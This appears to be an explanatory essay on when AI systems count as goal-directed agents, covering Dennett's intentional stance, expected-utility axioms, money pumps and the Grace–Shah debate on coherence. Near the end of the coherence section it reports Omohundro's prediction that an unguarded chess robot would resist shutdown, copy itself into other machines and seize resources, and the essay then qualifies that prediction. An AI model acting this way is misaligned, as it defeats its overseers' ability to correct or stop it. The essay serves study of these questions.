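# Selection, Coherence and Goals: When AI Systems Are Rightly Described as Agents

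## The argument from selection to goals, and its terms

Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about when a machine is rightly described as an agent, meaning something that pursues goals. According to one influential argument, selection processes such as evolution and the training of AI models remove self-defeating behaviour, and whatever survives acts as though it wanted something. The dispute is older than today's AI systems, and much of it depends on decision theory, the mathematical study of choice.

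We can describe a chess program by its code, which generates moves, scores the positions they lead to and picks the move with the best score. We can also say that the program wants to protect its queen, even if nothing in the code is labelled "want". An opponent will usually predict the program's moves better with the second description, because nobody can run the code in their head, but anyone who knows chess can work out what a player who wants to keep the queen would do when a bishop attacks it.

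In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a practical test for when it is apt to say that the program wants something. He called treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires the intentional stance, and said it is useful when there is reason to think the system is well designed for some end and when predicting its behavior from its design or physics is impractical. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* gives cases where the stance does not help. A table does not move, so there is nothing to predict, and supposing that a pocket calculator wants to get its sums right does not improve anyone's predictions of its answers.

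In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes that explaining behaviour by a goal is justified when the goal unites behaviours that the underlying mechanism does not. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many cues, and a physiological account of those behaviours would probably find nothing common to them that the animal's other behaviours lack. A thermostat does poorly on this test because one switch explains everything it does, although one could still say that it closed the switch at noon because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it at 65 and thought that closing the switch would warm it. A chess program does rather better, since it guards its queen in several ways, including retreating, blocking and counter-attacking.

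An intentional description accounts for a system in terms of beliefs, desires and goals. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour brings about some outcome and would change as needed to keep bringing it about. A system can have some goal-directedness without needing an intentional description. For example, a river that flows round a boulder on its way to the sea has a little goal-directedness, but predicting its course doesn't require attributing beliefs and desires to it.

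### The argument in four steps

Selection pressure is any process that keeps or strengthens some variants of a system over others because of what they do. Natural selection and training are both examples, and a system's revision of itself could be another. Dennett already thought that natural selection gives an observer grounds for ascribing beliefs and desires even to creatures on a distant planet. The argument at issue here is a longer version of that thought, with decision theory in the middle:

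1. Selection penalises self-defeating behaviour.
2. A system free of self-defeating behaviour has preference coherence, which means that its preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
3. A system with preference coherence is goal-directed.
4. Anyone who ascribes goals to a goal-directed system can reliably predict what it will do.

Whether selection penalises self-defeating behaviour depends on what evolution and training reward. Behaviour is self-defeating, in the sense used here, if it leaves an agent worse off by its own lights. This happens to the victim of a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave the trader poorer. Vulnerability to such losses is not enough to make a system reform itself, and the research project AI Impacts, in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), lists what else is needed.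 The system must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be a logical relation among preferences it cannot easily inspect. The realistic losses must be large enough to make the problem a priority. They must also motivate a repair, whereas the system might instead infer that losing money is fine because every trade along the way was good. Finally, the system must be able to change its own preferences. A developer could change them instead, but AI Impacts is less sure that coherence would then add anything to the developer's wish for the system's preferences to match the developer's own. It concludes that pressure towards coherence exists but may often be too weak to matter.

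The step from avoiding self-defeat to preference coherence is partly mathematical, because it depends on what the theorems prove, particularly whether a system that avoids every foreseeable loss must obey every axiom. It is also partly empirical, because experimenters can test whether the preferences of actual language models are consistent with one another.

The step from coherent preferences to goal-directedness is the most philosophically awkward part of the argument, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. The coherence theorems therefore can't establish goal-directedness on their own. AI Impacts offers a looser argument that a creature whose preferences become coherent will pursue much the same things as before, with less waste. If it wavers over whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen, it will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to acquire an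 unrelated desire, such as wanting to ride a dolphin. Because it wastes less, it pushes harder in the direction it was already going. This argument is plausible but not a proof, and testing it requires a way to measure how well a goal description fits a system.

The hard test of whether a goal predicts a system's behaviour is distribution shift, a change between the situations in which the system was trained or observed and those in which it now acts. A goal that neatly summarises past behaviour may still lead to wrong predictions about a new situation, in which case ascribing the goal only summarised what the system had already done.

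People in AI safety argue over all this because some forecasts of danger assume that capable systems will pursue goals consistently.

### Utility and the four axioms

A policy is the rule, explicit or learned, that determines what a system does in each situation. The thermostat's policy is to close the switch below 65 degrees and open it otherwise. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. A system maximises expected utility when it chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighting each possible outcome by its probability.

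In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, someone setting out on a long walk has to decide whether to take an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.6. Being dry but lumbered with an umbrella has utility 5, being wet has 0, and being dry with free hands has 10. So:

- taking the umbrella: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5
- leaving it at home: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

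Taking the umbrella is therefore the better choice. If the utilities are 4, 2 and 8 instead of 5, 0 and 10, the ranking of the outcomes is the same, but the choice changes. Taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it is better. A ranking of outcomes is not enough to determine choices under risk. The distances between the utilities also matter, and something has to fix them.

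A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is never worse and in at least one case better. Suppose two insurers charge the same premium, and one covers fire while the other covers fire and theft on otherwise identical terms. Buying the fire-only policy is dominated because it does just as well in a year without a theft and worse in a year with one. This is true however likely theft is, and arguments for the axioms often start from dominated strategies because judging them doesn't require probabilities.

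In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive utilities, distances included, from preferences. Their result concerns lotteries, a technical term for options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities; a certain outcome counts as a lottery with one prize. Write A ≿ B when an agent likes A at least as much as B, and A ≻ B when it strictly prefers A. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, gives the axioms in a form that differs slightly from the original and is easier to teach:

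- Completeness: for any lotteries A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A. Someone with job offers in Oslo and Lagos prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent, and "I can't compare them" is not a permitted answer.
- Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. Whoever prefers apples to pears and pears to quinces also prefers apples to quinces.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, there is a probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, at which the agent is indifferent between B and a lottery giving A with probability p and C otherwise. Even death can be the C: people cross a road to pick up a dropped £10 note.
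- Independence: if A ≿ B, then mixing each of them with the same chance of some C leaves the order as it was. Whoever prefers an apple to a pear also prefers a coin toss between an apple and a quince to a coin toss between a pear and a quince.

Stefánsson adds the assumption, which writers often forget, that only the final probabilities count. A prize of £5,000 for three heads in a row then has the same value as £5,000 for drawing the one yellow ball from an urn of eight balls.

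People dispute the axioms. Completeness looks reasonable for a choice among pension plans, but much less so for a choice between curing cancer and eradicating poverty. The economist Maurice Allais gave a counterexample to Independence. Many people offered £2,400 for certain or a 33-in-34 chance of £2,500 take the certain money. When offered a 34 per cent chance of £2,400 or a 33 per cent chance of £2,500, many of the same people go for the larger prize. The second pair is the first with a 66 per cent chance of nothing mixed into each option, so switching violates Independence. Some philosophers think switching is perfectly reasonable. Whether or not it is, no utility function over those sums of money fits the people who switch.

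The theorem itself is this. An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that

A ≿ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B),

where EU, the expected utility of a lottery, is the sum of u(outcome) × probability over its outcomes. Results of this kind go by the name of representation theorems, because the utility function represents the preferences. The function is unique apart from its zero point and its unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for one temperature.

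The distances between utilities come from preferences over gambles. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas and bananas to citrus fruit, and we set the utility of citrus at 0 and of apples at 1. If the agent finds a banana for sure exactly as good as a lottery with a 0.75 chance of an apple and a 0.25 chance of a citrus fruit, the banana's utility is 0.75.

The utilities represent the agent's preferences only in the sense that they describe them numerically. As Stefánsson notes, they need not correspond to anything the agent would recognise. A chess program could satisfy every axiom without storing a number for the queen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a stronger objection, raised by several philosophers, that preferences which fit an expected utility maximiser whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability also fit someone who does not maximise expected utility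 and whose degrees of belief break those laws. The mathematics does not determine which description is correct, so anyone who concludes that the agent really has the utilities needs a further reason.

The theorem also applies only if a system's preferences satisfy the axioms, and it doesn't establish that any system's preferences do. Completeness makes the axioms hard to satisfy, since it covers all possible lotteries, including many that the system will never face.

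### Four senses of "coherence"

The word "coherence" has several meanings in this debate, and it is easy to slide between them:

- consistent preferences, which is preference coherence as defined above;
- the same result on repeated runs. Error-incoherence, the share of a model's total error that comes from variation between repeated runs and not from a consistent mistake, is a measure of how far a model lacks this;
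- staying on a task over many steps. Dung treats planning over long spans as a dimension of agency in its own right, separate from goal-directedness;
- parts that work towards one end. A company that cycles through three chief executives, expanding into textiles one week and cutting everything but the core business the next, does not have this.

An example from AI Impacts, slightly extended, shows how all of these differ. Two people who want to go to different places share a car and keep taking turns driving. The car makes poor progress towards either place, so its parts are not working towards one end. Yet each driver's preferences may satisfy every axiom. And if they swap exactly every ten minutes, the car could follow the same useless route every day, making its behaviour identical across repeated runs.

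If only one of the drivers remains, she may be indifferent between the coast road and the motorway and toss a coin each morning. Her preferences are consistent and she always arrives, but her route varies from day to day. Or she may have consistent preferences but fall asleep at the wheel after an hour, in which case she lacks the ability to stay on the task.

Evidence about coherence in one sense may therefore be of little use in judging coherence in another. A language model that gives different answers on different runs may be indifferent between them, so the variation alone does not show that it violates Transitivity. Identical answers do not rule out a violation either, since a model can express the same circular preferences on every run.

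### Four views

Some writers hold that selection makes capable systems coherent, so that the more capable a system becomes, the more it will behave like an expected utility maximiser. On a view that descends from Dennett, saying that a system has goals just means that its behaviour can be predicted by treating it as having them. Others think that goals are structures inside a system, and that behaviour is only evidence of them. Some researchers cite experiments to deny that more capable systems are more coherent. A person can hold more than one of these views. Someone who believes both that selection produces coherent preferences and that goals are inner structures, for instance, would want to examine a system's internals before saying what its goals are.

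## The view that selection makes capable systems coherent

In 2007 and 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would end up much alike, whatever methods their builders used. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) claimed that self-improvement makes systems converge on the expected-utility maximiser of von Neumann's economics. Economists have long used this agent as a model of people. It fits people rather badly, but Omohundro expected it to fit machines much better.

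Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* presents the argument in terms of competence. Accepting trades that guarantee a loss interferes with acting competently, so sophisticated systems probably won't accept them, and will therefore behave as if they maximised expected utility.

### From avoidable losses to consistent values

The simplest avoidable loss comes from preferences that run in a circle. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a job candidate in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A) but prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 (contract C) because it pays a lot more. If there is also an associate professorship at $5,500 (contract B), and the candidate puts rank first whenever the difference in pay is small, he prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, though none of these preferences looks irrational on its own.

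Now let the dean charge one cent for each change of contract. The candidate starts with contract A and a dollar:

- he pays a cent to swap A for C, and has 99 cents left;
- he pays a cent to swap C for B, and has 98 cents left;
- he pays a cent to swap B for A, and has 97 cents left.

The candidate now holds the contract he started with and is three cents poorer. His preferences have not changed, so the dean can repeat the swaps, and after 33 rounds the candidate has contract A and one cent. In Gustafsson's version, the candidate pays only for the last swap in the circle, but he still loses money he could have kept along with his contract.

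Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, uses the same kind of example with pizza toppings in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), and he is careful not to overstate what it proves. There are six ways to rank three toppings without ties, and any of them would stop the losses. The argument therefore gives a reason to have some ranking, but no reason to prefer pineapple to mushrooms.

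A ranking still lacks the distances that a utility function needs, and Yudkowsky's hospital example shows where they could come from. An administrator called Robert has $100 million to spend. He doesn't care about money at all, and he wants to save as many lives as possible, counting each life equally. His options include:

| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver transplant for a five-year-old | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |
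| Dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | about $33,000 |
| Hygiene training for nurses | $10,000 | 100 | $100 |

Suppose Robert pays for the transplant and turns down the other two. He is willing to spend a million dollars to save one life but unwilling to spend $100 to save another. If he cancelled the transplant and bought the machine and the training, he would save 103 lives instead of one and have $890,000 left to save more. Whenever Robert pays more for one life than he refuses to pay for another, he can move money between them and save more people. The only way to rule out such improvements is to set a cutoff, say $500,000 per life, then fund every option that costs less per life and refuse any that costs more.

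A wish to save as many people as possible, which mentions no prices, leads to behaviour that fits a single price for a life. In an experiment that Yudkowsky cites, most people got angry at Robert for even weighing Johnny's transplant against other uses of the money. But Robert need not have a price in mind. He might find the idea repugnant and simply rearrange the budget until he can't see how to save anyone else. If he accepts every option below $500,000 a life and rejects every option above $600,000, with none in between, then prices of $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well. A single price also fits less well when options are large. Robert can't buy a programme that saves 100,000 lives for $200 million, although it costs only $2,000 a life, because he has only $100 million.

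The example also works if Robert doesn't value all lives equally. He might think one child is worth five grandparents, in which case counting lives no longer measures what he wants. Yudkowsky handles this with an example about trading fruit. Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange, so she has lost three apples and gained nothing. We can say this without knowing how much she likes oranges. If no set of exchange rates fits her trades, she could have rearranged them to get more of some fruit and no less of any other. If consistent exchange rates do exist, we can express them all in a common unit, and the result is a utility function.

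Yudkowsky treats probabilities the same way. Someone who assigns a coin a 60 per cent chance of heads and a 70 per cent chance of tails will value a gamble that gives 0.8 apples on either result at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they will trade a whole apple for a guaranteed 0.8 of one. If their probabilities add up to only 0.9, they will refuse to trade one apple for a guaranteed 1.1, because they value the offer at 0.99.

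He also shows how the Allais preferences, which violate Independence, can lose a person money. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. Suppose such a person will get nothing if a coin lands heads, and a prize set by a switch if it lands tails. Setting A gives a certain $1 million and setting B gives a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. The switch starts at A. Before the toss, A amounts to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and B to a 45 per cent chance of $5 million, so they pay a cent to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, setting A now guarantees $1 million, so they pay another cent to move it back. They end up one cent poorer on heads, and two cents poorer on tails, than if they had left the switch alone.

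Yudkowsky says that these demonstrations are not proofs, and that the real theorems are harder. Of those theorems, he thinks Abraham Wald's complete class theorem matters most for choice under uncertainty. In a review of *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, John Wentworth stresses that the essay never mentions the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, and that critics who attack that theorem have often failed to address the essay's argument. Completeness looks like the weakest axiom. Omohundro (2007) defended it briefly in a talk called *Self-Improving AI*, saying that a system might have to choose between any two outcomes, so it had better be able to compare them. Critics dispute whether having to choose requires having a preference.

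### Three ways to remove an inconsistency

A money pump doesn't by itself make an agent more coherent. The candidate could go on paying the dean for the rest of his career. Katja Grace, the main author of the AI Impacts summary, remarks that coherence arguments won't "fly in from the platonic realm" and reform anyone. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) lists three ways they could make a difference: the agent could reform itself, the process that produces the agent could make it more coherent, or coherent agents could outcompete incoherent ones.

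Omohundro relied mainly on self-reform because evolution corrects behaviour only in situations that come up. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) described a male bird that mistook its reflection in the shiny bumper of his family's car for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. The flaw persisted because birds hadn't evolved among shiny bumpers. If they had, the ones that ignored the bumpers would have left more offspring.

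A system that can rewrite itself can look for circular preferences and remove them before anyone exploits them. It has a strong reason to do so, because each improvement benefits everything it does afterwards. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, adds that the system will remove its inconsistencies only if doing so doesn't take too many resources. Taken to its limit, this process produces an agent that maximises expected utility.

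Omohundro thought such a system would go further and write down its utility function. Its designers may have left its goals implicit in some complicated algorithm, and the system needs to state them clearly if the changes made by its later versions are to serve them. Writing its preferences as a utility function also easily rules out circular preferences, because numbers have a fixed order. The system then has reason to protect the function from change. If an agent that loves books came to value burning them, it would spend the rest of its existence doing things that are terrible by its present standards. He allows some odd exceptions, such as an agent that deliberately acquires a taste for revenge and lets its rivals know, since the threat could deter them from attacking.

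The argument is weakest in explaining why an agent would reform itself. *AI prediction case study 5*, a LessWrong post on Omohundro's paper, objects that being exploitable does not by itself drive an agent to become rational. The candidate can stop losing money by no longer talking to the dean, and keep the circular preferences. But if a system meets many swindlers, avoiding each one may take more effort than fixing its preferences.

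Designers might remove the incoherence instead. A shopping assistant that loses its customers' money on circular trades is a bad product, and its makers will correct it or stop selling it. But their corrections can also change a system that is already coherent. Grace imagines a user who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and whose AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. If the AI simply values red balls more on Tuesdays, its preferences are consistent and give it no internal reason to change. But the user and the AI together have done worse than they could have, so the user has reason to change the AI.

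Competition requires the least of the system, since a trader with circular preferences may go bankrupt and leave the market without ever learning why. Omohundro pointed out that rivals have an incentive to find irrationalities and exploit them for money, and he saw the same process between species. But rivals can exploit only the irrationalities they have found. The strongest form of the view holds that capable systems will be coherent even in situations nobody has yet met, so it depends on self-reform, or on designers who look ahead in the same way. Grace works out her argument only for self-reform, and says she expects the other routes to be similar but hasn't thought them through.

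### A force and not a proof

Grace was replying to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who had pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Even a creature that only twitches on the ground, which Grace calls Alex, perfectly maximises expected utility if we assign utility 1 to whatever it does in each situation and 0 to everything else. If Alex maximises expected utility, then knowing that an AI system will do so too doesn't seem to help us predict what the system will do.

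Grace accepts the construction but denies that it settles the matter. Her first reply is that the question is about probability. Coherence can make twitching rarer without making it impossible, just as the price of petrol leaves people free to spend their weekends driving in circles, though few do. The construction shows only that coherence alone never reduces the probability of a behaviour to zero, which is a very weak claim.

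Grace's second reply is that an observer's ability to find a utility function for Alex doesn't mean that Alex has it. This answers the objection that the probabilities don't move either if every creature is already coherent. Suppose Alex twitches because its urge to crawl left towards food and its urge to crawl right towards water keep interrupting each other. Alex is failing by its own standards, because it gets neither. If it can notice this and change itself, it will stop twitching and get one and then the other. Its behaviour changes even though an observer could have described the old behaviour as exactly what Alex wanted.

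Her more realistic case is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership. It offers $5 a week for a basic membership, agrees to pay $7 for one that adds morning classes, and then accepts $1 off in return for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. This may be fine by the assistant's own standards if it likes saying yes to salespeople. But if it wants the user to have a good membership and keep their money, and weighs the two aims differently in each comparison, it is giving away a dollar a week for nothing, and its own preference for keeping the money gives it a reason to change how it decides.

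Both cases depend on the system containing preferences that its behaviour doesn't fully reveal. To make this plausible, Grace describes two parked cars, each with a couple in it. One couple is happy sitting there. In the other, one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are stationary, but the second is likely to drive off once the couple agree.

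Alex could in principle end its inner conflict by coming to want exactly the twitches it already performs, which would make it coherent but leave it still twitching on the ground. Grace thinks this is very unlikely. AI systems that have preferences probably begin by caring about fairly normal things, such as money, points or clicks, and reform would lead them to pursue those things more shrewdly.

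Grace offers this as a set of plausible guesses. Nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is, and humans still have the Allais preferences after hundreds of thousands of years of exposure to it. This counts against the view, but less than it might seem to, because engineers have built computers that quickly did things humans took ages to evolve. Seeming inconsistent may also have helped our ancestors, since hypocrisy can be useful to a social animal. A more central gap in the argument, which Grace also admits, is that it isn't clear an incoherent creature should want to become coherent, judged by its own preferences. She assumes that the losses from incoherence do give it a reason to, and suspects that in practice such creatures often want to.

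### Weak goals and strong goals

Shah answered in the comments on Grace's essay that she had mistaken his target. He thought the argument for coherence worked if we assume that an agent cares about things, and that these are reasonably simple, unlike an exact sequence of twitches. But that assumes goal-directedness from the start. He was objecting to an argument he used to hear from others, which assumes only intelligence: a superintelligent system will follow the principles of rationality, so it will maximise expected utility, so it will pursue dangerous subgoals. He thought a superintelligent expert system, a program that answers questions in a specialist field, might not care about anything. He also questioned whether GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, cared about anything.

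In response, Grace distinguished two senses of "having goals". A system weakly has goals if it has some sort of drive towards something, at least sometimes, and strongly has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. She claimed that weak goals tend to become strong ones. She thought the force pushing them to do so is probably absent at zero goal-directedness, and she didn't know whether it becomes substantial as soon as a system has any goals or only when the system is already close to maximising. Shah said that this made sense to him and that he didn't know how strong the effect was either. He thought the relatively weak step was the earlier one, from being intelligent to having goals even weakly.

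I̶n̶d̶e̶e̶d̶ the original arguments bear Shah out.

Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that is trying to accomplish some goal, and Yudkowsky assumes that Robert wants to save lives before examining his budget, so neither argument shows that a system with no goals would acquire one. How much this matters depends on how people build AI. If they train systems to get things done, weak goals may arise easily. Shah himself thought on balance that a superintelligent system would care about things, but he didn't find it obvious.

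In the same comments, Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, raised an objection that Grace's distinction doesn't resolve. He said he didn't know what it means for a real system to be a coherent maximiser of expected utility, and he doubted that anyone else did. If we infer preferences from behaviour, Alex counts as coherent and the original problem remains. Grace wants to use inner preferences instead, but her account of them in a footnote again describes behaviour. She suggests that an inner preference would be something that tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances.

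Ngo compared utility to the health points of a character in a computer game, who dies when the points run out. He said that one could prove theorems about health points, and that they are clearly related to health, but that a doctor would make little progress by trying to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible. Another commenter replied that a proof that good triage requires something like health points would be a great advance in medicine, even if it left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed that such a score could help doctors decide whom to treat first. But he thought it would mislead anyone trying to understand how a liver works, and that utility functions similarly mislead people trying to understand how an AI system works.

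I think Ngo's objection does more damage to the explanation than to the forecast.

An experimenter doesn't need a theory of a system's inner preferences to count how often it loses money on circular trades, just as a doctor doesn't need a theory of the liver to predict that untreated patients will die.

### What the view predicts

If the view is right, more capable systems should be harder to exploit. They should refuse at some point when offered a circular series of trades that would leave them worse off, and a single set of exchange rates should fit their choices better than it fits those of weaker systems. The improvement should come first where losses are large and easy to notice. A system that left a harmful inconsistency in place, despite being able to detect and repair it, would be evidence against the view, but inconsistencies that never cause losses are not.

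Omohundro's comparison with evolution suggests a more precise test. Systems shaped only by selection should behave consistently in familiar situations but may behave foolishly in new ones, like the bird at the bumper. Systems that examine and revise themselves should be consistent in both. An experimenter could offer a system money pumps with familiar goods, then with goods it has never encountered.

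Grace's hypotheses are about how a system changes over time. She would be wrong about where the force toward coherence leads if systems often came out of a reform with desires unrelated to their earlier ones, or with exchange rates outside the range in which their earlier rates varied.

Yudkowsky says that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, so even a very powerful machine may have some circular preferences, but he expects people to be unable to spot them. Reliably pumping money out of a system much more capable than oneself would therefore be good evidence against the view. Failing to find a way to do this is weaker evidence for the view, because the person looking may just not be clever enough.

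In the most alarming predictions, Omohundro (2008) argued that a chess-playing robot built without special precautions would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. The robot can't win games while it is switched off, and almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. But these predictions assume both that the robot is coherent and that it cares how many games it wins in the future. A robot that only wanted to make the best move in the current position could have perfectly consistent preferences and no reason to resist being turned off after the game.

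## The view that having goals means being predictable as having them

Grace's reply to Shah depends on preferences that a system's behaviour doesn't fully reveal, and Ngo doubted that anyone could say what those preferences are. Dennett doesn't need such preferences, because on his view having goals just means being predictable as having them.

Dennett reached this view in two stages. In *Intentional Systems* he declined to say whether a chess computer really has beliefs. Its opponent could talk of "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots" instead and make the same predictions. Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) made the stronger claim that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense.

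### Three ways to predict a system

The intentional stance is one of three methods of prediction that Dennett compares. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its material and the laws of physics. A cook does this when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. The method works for everything in principle, but it is impractical for predicting what a computer will do.

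Someone taking the design stance predicts that a thing will do what it was designed to do, ignoring what it is made of. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring from how it is set, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The prediction fails if the clock is broken or someone has tampered with it, and then only physics can predict what it will do.

The intentional stance is riskier still, because it also assumes that the system is designed well enough to do whatever is most rational given its goals and information. Anyone who expects the best move from a chess program that is weak in endgames will sometimes be wrong, even though the program is running exactly as its programmers wrote it. Dennett adds that one person can use all three stances on the same machine: the intentional stance when playing against it, the design stance when improving it and the physical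 stance when repairing it.

Predictions made from the intentional stance are often loose. A chess position may allow dozens of legal moves, of which perhaps six are reasonable, and the stance may only narrow the options to those six. Dennett counts this as a success. Similarly, nobody can predict exactly what a stock trader will buy, but someone who knows what the trader wants may be very confident that he won't buy shares in utilities today.

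### Working out what a system believes and wants

The observer first decides to treat the system as a rational agent, then works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will do what would best serve those desires if those beliefs were true. In an example from Dennett's earlier paper, a mouse sees a cat at the mousehole on its left and cheese at the one on its right. It ought to believe that the cat is on the left and the cheese on the right, and it ought to want to eat and to stay alive, so the observer predicts that it will go right. The observer can do this without knowing anything about mouse brains or how this mouse behaved in earlier experiments.

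Dennett gives rules for the middle two steps. An observer should ascribe belief in all the truths that are relevant to the system's interests and that its experience has made available. For example, people in a room don't normally learn the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers, because it doesn't matter to them, although they could easily count. This rule ascribes slightly too much, because people forget things, and it leaves out false beliefs, which need a special explanation. A man may believe something false because a clever friend with no motive to deceive him told him so. For desires, the observer starts with survival, food, comfort, the absence of pain and a few others, then adds whatever the system believes is a means to them. Bizarre or self-destructive desires also need a special explanation.

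The observer also starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational and lowers that estimate when it makes mistakes. If a creature draws an obvious conclusion about food but fails to draw the same kind of conclusion about predators, the observer can write a separate rule for each subject. But as the observer adds more such rules, the predictions depend less on beliefs and desires, and eventually the observer is using the design stance.

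### The lectern and the thermostat

An observer has to ascribe beliefs and desires together. We can infer that a man standing under a tree probably believes it is raining, but only if we assume he wants to stay dry. An observer who is free to choose both the belief and the desire can make almost any behaviour look rational.

Dennett raises this objection himself, using the lectern in the room where he is speaking. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. If being predictable in this way makes the lectern an agent, then everything is an agent.

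He replies that attributing a belief and a desire to the lectern doesn't help anyone predict what it will do. We already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we chose the belief and desire to fit. The same reply applies to the utility function that Shah's argument assigns to Alex, the twitching creature, because nobody could write that function down without already knowing what Alex does in every situation.

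The reply excludes the lectern but admits lightning and apple trees. An electrician gave Dennett useful advice about protecting a water pump by telling him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground, but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths. Dennett also recommends that people in places where storms come late plant apple varieties that are cautious about concluding that spring has come. The method works a little on lightning and extremely well on people, and Dennett doesn't try to draw a line between things that really have beliefs and things we merely find it handy to treat that way.

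This view may seem to ignore an obvious difference between a person and a thermostat. Dennett responds by asking what the thermostat's supposed beliefs are about. If an engineer connected the same device to a different sensor and switch, it would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in it is specifically about heat. Now suppose the engineer gives it a camera that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to infer that it is probably somewhere cold when told it is in Winnipeg in December, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes the device harder to move to another job without rebuilding it. Eventually, only one account of what its internal states are about makes sense.

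Dennett's test is based only on behaviour, but a system needs a complicated internal structure to pass it in full. The best-known challenge to that claim is Ned Block's imagined machine, which converses by looking up stored replies.

### The Martian who needs only physics

If being an agent depends on predictive power, it seems to depend on who is predicting. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection with Dennett by imagining Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. To them, we would be as simple as thermostats are to engineers. We would then seem to have beliefs from our own point of view but not from theirs.

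Dennett answers that people are free to adopt the stance or not, but whether it succeeds is objective. A Martian watching a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors can calculate the exact movements of the broker's fingers on the telephone and of his vocal cords. But countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. A Martian who doesn't see this has missed something real, even if its calculations are accurate.

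He then imagines a prediction contest between the Martian and an observer from Earth. The Earthling hears Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen, ask her husband whether he is coming home within the hour with his boss, and tell him to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will arrive within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only after calculating the whole journey, including the braking that prevents a collision at a junction five miles away. The Earthling can make the prediction without knowing about the junction, because a man who wants to get home will brake to avoid a collision.

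This is close to what goal-directedness means, since the husband's behaviour would change to bring about the same outcome. Dennett's earlier paper gives a laboratory example. Suppose a mouse has learned to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose to get food, and the experimenter then moves the bar an inch further away. A law that connects the stimulus to the mouse's bodily movements predicts that the mouse will take four steps and miss the bar. Someone who thinks that the mouse wants food, and that it believes the bar will provide it, predicts a fifth step.

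### Real patterns

Some critics have taken Dennett to be saying that beliefs are useful fictions, and he gave them some encouragement. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore quote his sketch of a consensus he saw emerging that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs or desires, although talk of them is "practically indispensable".

Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that talk of goals is more than a fiction. His main example is a set of pictures made of black and white dots. Each has ten rows of ninety dots, and in each row ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, producing five black squares with gaps between them. A program then flips some of the dots at random.

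One way to send such a picture to somebody is to list all 900 dots, using one bit for each. Another is to send the rule for the squares, followed by a list of exceptions. If the program has flipped 1 per cent of the dots, there are about nine exceptions. Ten bits are enough to give the position of each, so the exceptions take about 90 bits, and the whole message is far shorter than 900. Cleverer codes do better still. If each dot has a probability p of being flipped, information theory gives the smallest average number of bits per dot that will identify the exceptions:

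H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

For the noise levels in Dennett's pictures, this gives the following totals:

| Dots flipped | Bits needed for the exceptions | Bits saved out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
| 33% | 823 | 77 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

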